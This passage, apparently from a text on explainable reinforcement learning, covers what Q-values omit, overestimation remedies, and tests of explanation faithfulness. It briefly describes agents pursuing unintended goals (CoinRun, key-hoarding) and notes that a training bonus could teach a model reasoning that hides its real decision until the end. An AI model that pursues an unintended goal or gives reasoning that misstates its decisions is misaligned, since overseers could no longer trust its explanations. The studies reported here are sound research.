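Other agents choose the action with the highest Q-value, but only from a short list of proposed actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such methods. The proposals can come from a network that only imitates recorded behavior. An agent may therefore not choose action B because B was never proposed, even if B has a higher Q-value than the chosen action.

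### A foil's value covers one different move

A foil's Q-value, like its map of expected visits, covers only a single departure from the policy, while the person asking may have a whole plan in mind. Suppose a robot can reach the table in six moves by going right. Going left takes it to a hatch that leads straight to the table, but it has never learned that the hatch opens, so its policy there is to turn back. The Q-value for going left is therefore based on turning back, even if the person meant going through the hatch.

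| Behavior | Moves to the table | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 6 | 0.59 |
| Go left once, then continue as usual | 8 | 0.48 |
| Go left, then through the hatch | 2 | 0.90 |

If someone asks the robot why it didn't go left, it can truthfully report 0.48 for left and 0.59 for the action it chose. This doesn't answer the question if the person meant "why didn't you use the hatch?"

In principle, we can calculate the value of the plan from advantages under the robot's own policy:

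value of the plan − value of the policy = Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ), summed over the moves of the plan

Going left has an advantage of 0.48 − 0.59 = −0.11. At the hatch, going through is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.53, so going through has an advantage of 0.47. The total is −0.11 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.31, which is the gap between 0.90 and 0.59. But this calculation needs an accurate value for going through the hatch, and a greedy robot that had one would already be using the hatch.

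This problem doesn't arise if the agent's policy is optimal and its Q-values are correct. The Q-value for going left is then the value of the best plan that starts by going left, so a low value means that all such plans would do poorly. If the policy is still learning, a low value means only that the agent would do poorly if it went left and then acted as it usually does.

### Rarely tried actions

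The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. This affects the value gaps used to choose clips, and it also affects Q-learning, which uses the largest Q-value in the next state at every update. Suppose a state has three actions, each worth 0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate will average about 0.85 instead of 0, and the update passes this error back to the previous state. If this happened in every later state, with γ at 0.9, the errors could add up to about 7.6.

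Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two tables, A and B. To update A, the program uses A to pick the best next action and B to evaluate it:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ], where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, ·)

The program chooses at random which table to update, and swaps their roles accordingly. If the errors in the two tables are independent, an action that looks good in A by luck gets an ordinary score in B. This removes the overestimate but can cause an underestimate, because the action with the highest score in A is sometimes the wrong one.

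| True values of the three actions | True maximum | Average with one table | Average with two tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.63 |

Actor-critic agents often use a similar remedy. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) describes twin critics as a common strategy against overestimation. The agent usually takes the smaller of their two estimates, which makes training more stable but can distort an explanation. Suppose the critics estimate the value of going right at 0.70 and 0.68, and of going left at 0.90 and 0.40. The averages are close, at 0.69 and 0.65, but the smaller estimates are 0.68 and 0.40, so going left looks much worse, mainly because the critics disagree about it. The agent would explain its choice better by saying it is unsure what would happen on the left than by saying left is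 worth 0.40.

A larger ensemble, a set of networks trained from different starting points, gives a better measure of disagreement. But it can't reveal an error that all the networks share, and they may well share one about an action missing from all their training data. In a table, an untried action is easy to recognize because it has a count of zero and keeps its starting value, whereas a neural network outputs a value for every action, tried or not. For example, if a car has only steered by up to 10 degrees, and the larger angles in that range gave better results, the network may extend the trend and give a high value to steering by 40 degrees, even though that would put the car in a ditch.

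An agent that is still learning can correct such an overestimate, since a high value makes it more likely to try the action. An underestimate is more likely to last when the agent chooses greedily, so the foil's value may be too low because of one unlucky experience long ago. An agent that learns only from fixed, recorded data can't correct either error.

### What an accurate value omits

A correct Q-value doesn't show which features of the state mattered. If the object-sorting arm has a Q-value of 0.7 for moving right, it could be relying on the object's color, its shape or a shadow on the table. Saulières puts explanations by features and explanations by expected outcomes in separate groups. One way to look for important features is to blur parts of an image and map how much the policy changes. But Milani and colleagues report that the conclusions people draw from such maps are highly subjective.

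The value also doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. A value of 0.7 could come from a long history of similar outcomes or from a few lucky runs, and it could depend heavily on one experience. Counting how often an experience occurred doesn't measure how strongly the estimate depends on it. Milani and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Gottesman's group that looks for recorded transitions whose removal would greatly change the estimated values of the starting states. The method can help users judge whether the agent had enough data and what kind is missing.

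Finally, a Q-value measures success by the designer's reward. If the reward depends only on reaching the table, an accurate value of 0.81 does not show whether the robot will knock over a lamp on the way.

An agent trained with the right reward may still learn to pursue a different goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun from the end of the level to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and still ran to the end. During training, "I go right because that usually gets the coin" would have predicted the outcome accurately, but it would not have shown that the agent wasn't looking for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

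In another of their tasks, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. During training, a high value for heading to a key would have fitted both an agent that had learned to seek chests and one that had learned to seek keys.

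### Testing the numbers and the reasons

Forced rollouts, the test runs suggested earlier to correct outdated success counts, are the most direct way to test a predicted outcome. With 400 runs and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±5 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such actions is about ±7 points, and detecting a five-point difference takes roughly 770 runs per action. Using the same random events for both actions usually reduces the number of runs needed.

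Rollouts require a way to return to the same state. This is easy with a language model, because a program can feed it the text so far and let it continue. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked their critic this way. They also found that most steps in a solution hardly changed the chance of a correct answer. For those steps, the answer to "why this and not that?" might be that the choice made little difference.

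A Q-value that doesn't match the rollouts can still be a faithful explanation, because the agent may have acted on a wrong estimate, as the blackjack agent did when it stopped too early. Yau and colleagues list several possible causes of a mismatch, including a difference between the training and test environments, bias in the learning method, and the way the agent replayed past experience.

Calibration checks also need forced actions, because in ordinary episodes the agent mostly takes the actions it prefers. Suppose it predicts a 90% chance of success for those actions and succeeds 90% of the time, but predicts 20% for the foils when it would succeed with them 60% of the time. A check on ordinary episodes would find almost perfect calibration, but every contrastive answer would exaggerate the difference between the preferred action and the foil.

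To test whether an explanation gives the real reason for an action, we have to change that supposed reason and observe the effect. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the features, states or data that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. This can miss the real reason for a choice. In room 0, both doors are equally good, so removing whatever made the robot go right could make it go left without affecting its performance. Measuring how the action changes would avoid this problem.

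Removal tests can also contradict each other. Suppose the probability that a robot goes right is 0.3, plus 0.4 if at least one of its two cameras detects the table, plus 0.2 if its battery is low. If both cameras detect the table and the battery is low, the probability is 0.9.

| Explanation | Probability with only this feature | Probability without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| The left camera detected the table | 0.7 | 0.9 |
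| The battery was low | 0.5 | 0.7 |

One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the named feature and checks how close the result stays to 0.9. The camera does better on this test. The battery does better on another test, comprehensiveness, which removes the named feature and checks how far the result falls. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third for numerical importance scores, can rank explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the right test depends on the claim being made and what people need the explanation for. Sufficiency is the right test for "The camera signal was enough to make me favor going right", and comprehensiveness is the right one for "I would have been less likely to go right with a full battery".

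If a language model reasons in text before it acts, researchers can edit the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a model's decisions after complete reasoning, truncated reasoning and neutral filler. If filler leads to the same decision, the content of the reasoning probably didn't matter. It also trains models with a 30% bonus for correct decisions that change when the reasoning is cut short. The bonus could make the reasoning matter more, but could also teach a model to lean toward the wrong decision until the final sentence.

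### Recent tests of whether explanations predict behavior

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict what the agent will do elsewhere. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), 100 people had to work out an agent's goal. Four Ms. Pac-Man agents had each been trained with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each participant answered four questions with each type of explanation, and guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

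| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the image areas that influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video of a similar past experience worked best by far. But it also let people watch the agent play, and the study didn't compare it with a random clip, so we can't tell how much choosing a similar moment helped. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose lives, because only that agent had negative rewards. People identified its goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three agents.

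Participants were poor judges of how well they understood the explanations. They rated their understanding of the video and of the next-action description almost equally, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the next-action description, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of three agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of the form "if we change the state like this, the agent will do that." A program then made each change and ran the agent. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 41 scenarios and three runs.

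| How the system produced the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Explanation tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Tools, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Tools, then testing each claim on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The last method splits a draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. If the draft attributes an action to nearby iron, for example, the program can remove the iron and check whether the agent acts differently. It then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without these tests helped very little, so the improvement didn't come from rewriting alone.

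Each explanation led to its own predictions, and some were easier than others, so the score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. The method checks claims the same way the benchmark scores them, by editing states and running the agent, so it may do less well on other tests. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations helped people. Checking the claims also raised the number of tokens (pieces of text that a language model processes) used per question from about 15,000 to 39,000.

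Correct predictions don't always come from a faithful explanation. Kim and colleagues also tested models that predict diabetes, credit risk and repeat offending from tables of data. A language model that used no explanation tools scored 0.74, the highest of any method, where guessing would score 0.5. It could rely on prior knowledge of these topics. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models, the language model's score fell (to 0.60 in their table, but 0.68 in their text), while the claim-testing method's score stayed at about 0.7.

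The same problem affects simple robot tasks, such as predicting that the six-room robot will avoid an exit. A better test would use a robot with an unusual habit, such as always taking the left-hand route, and check whether the explanation helps people predict this habit.
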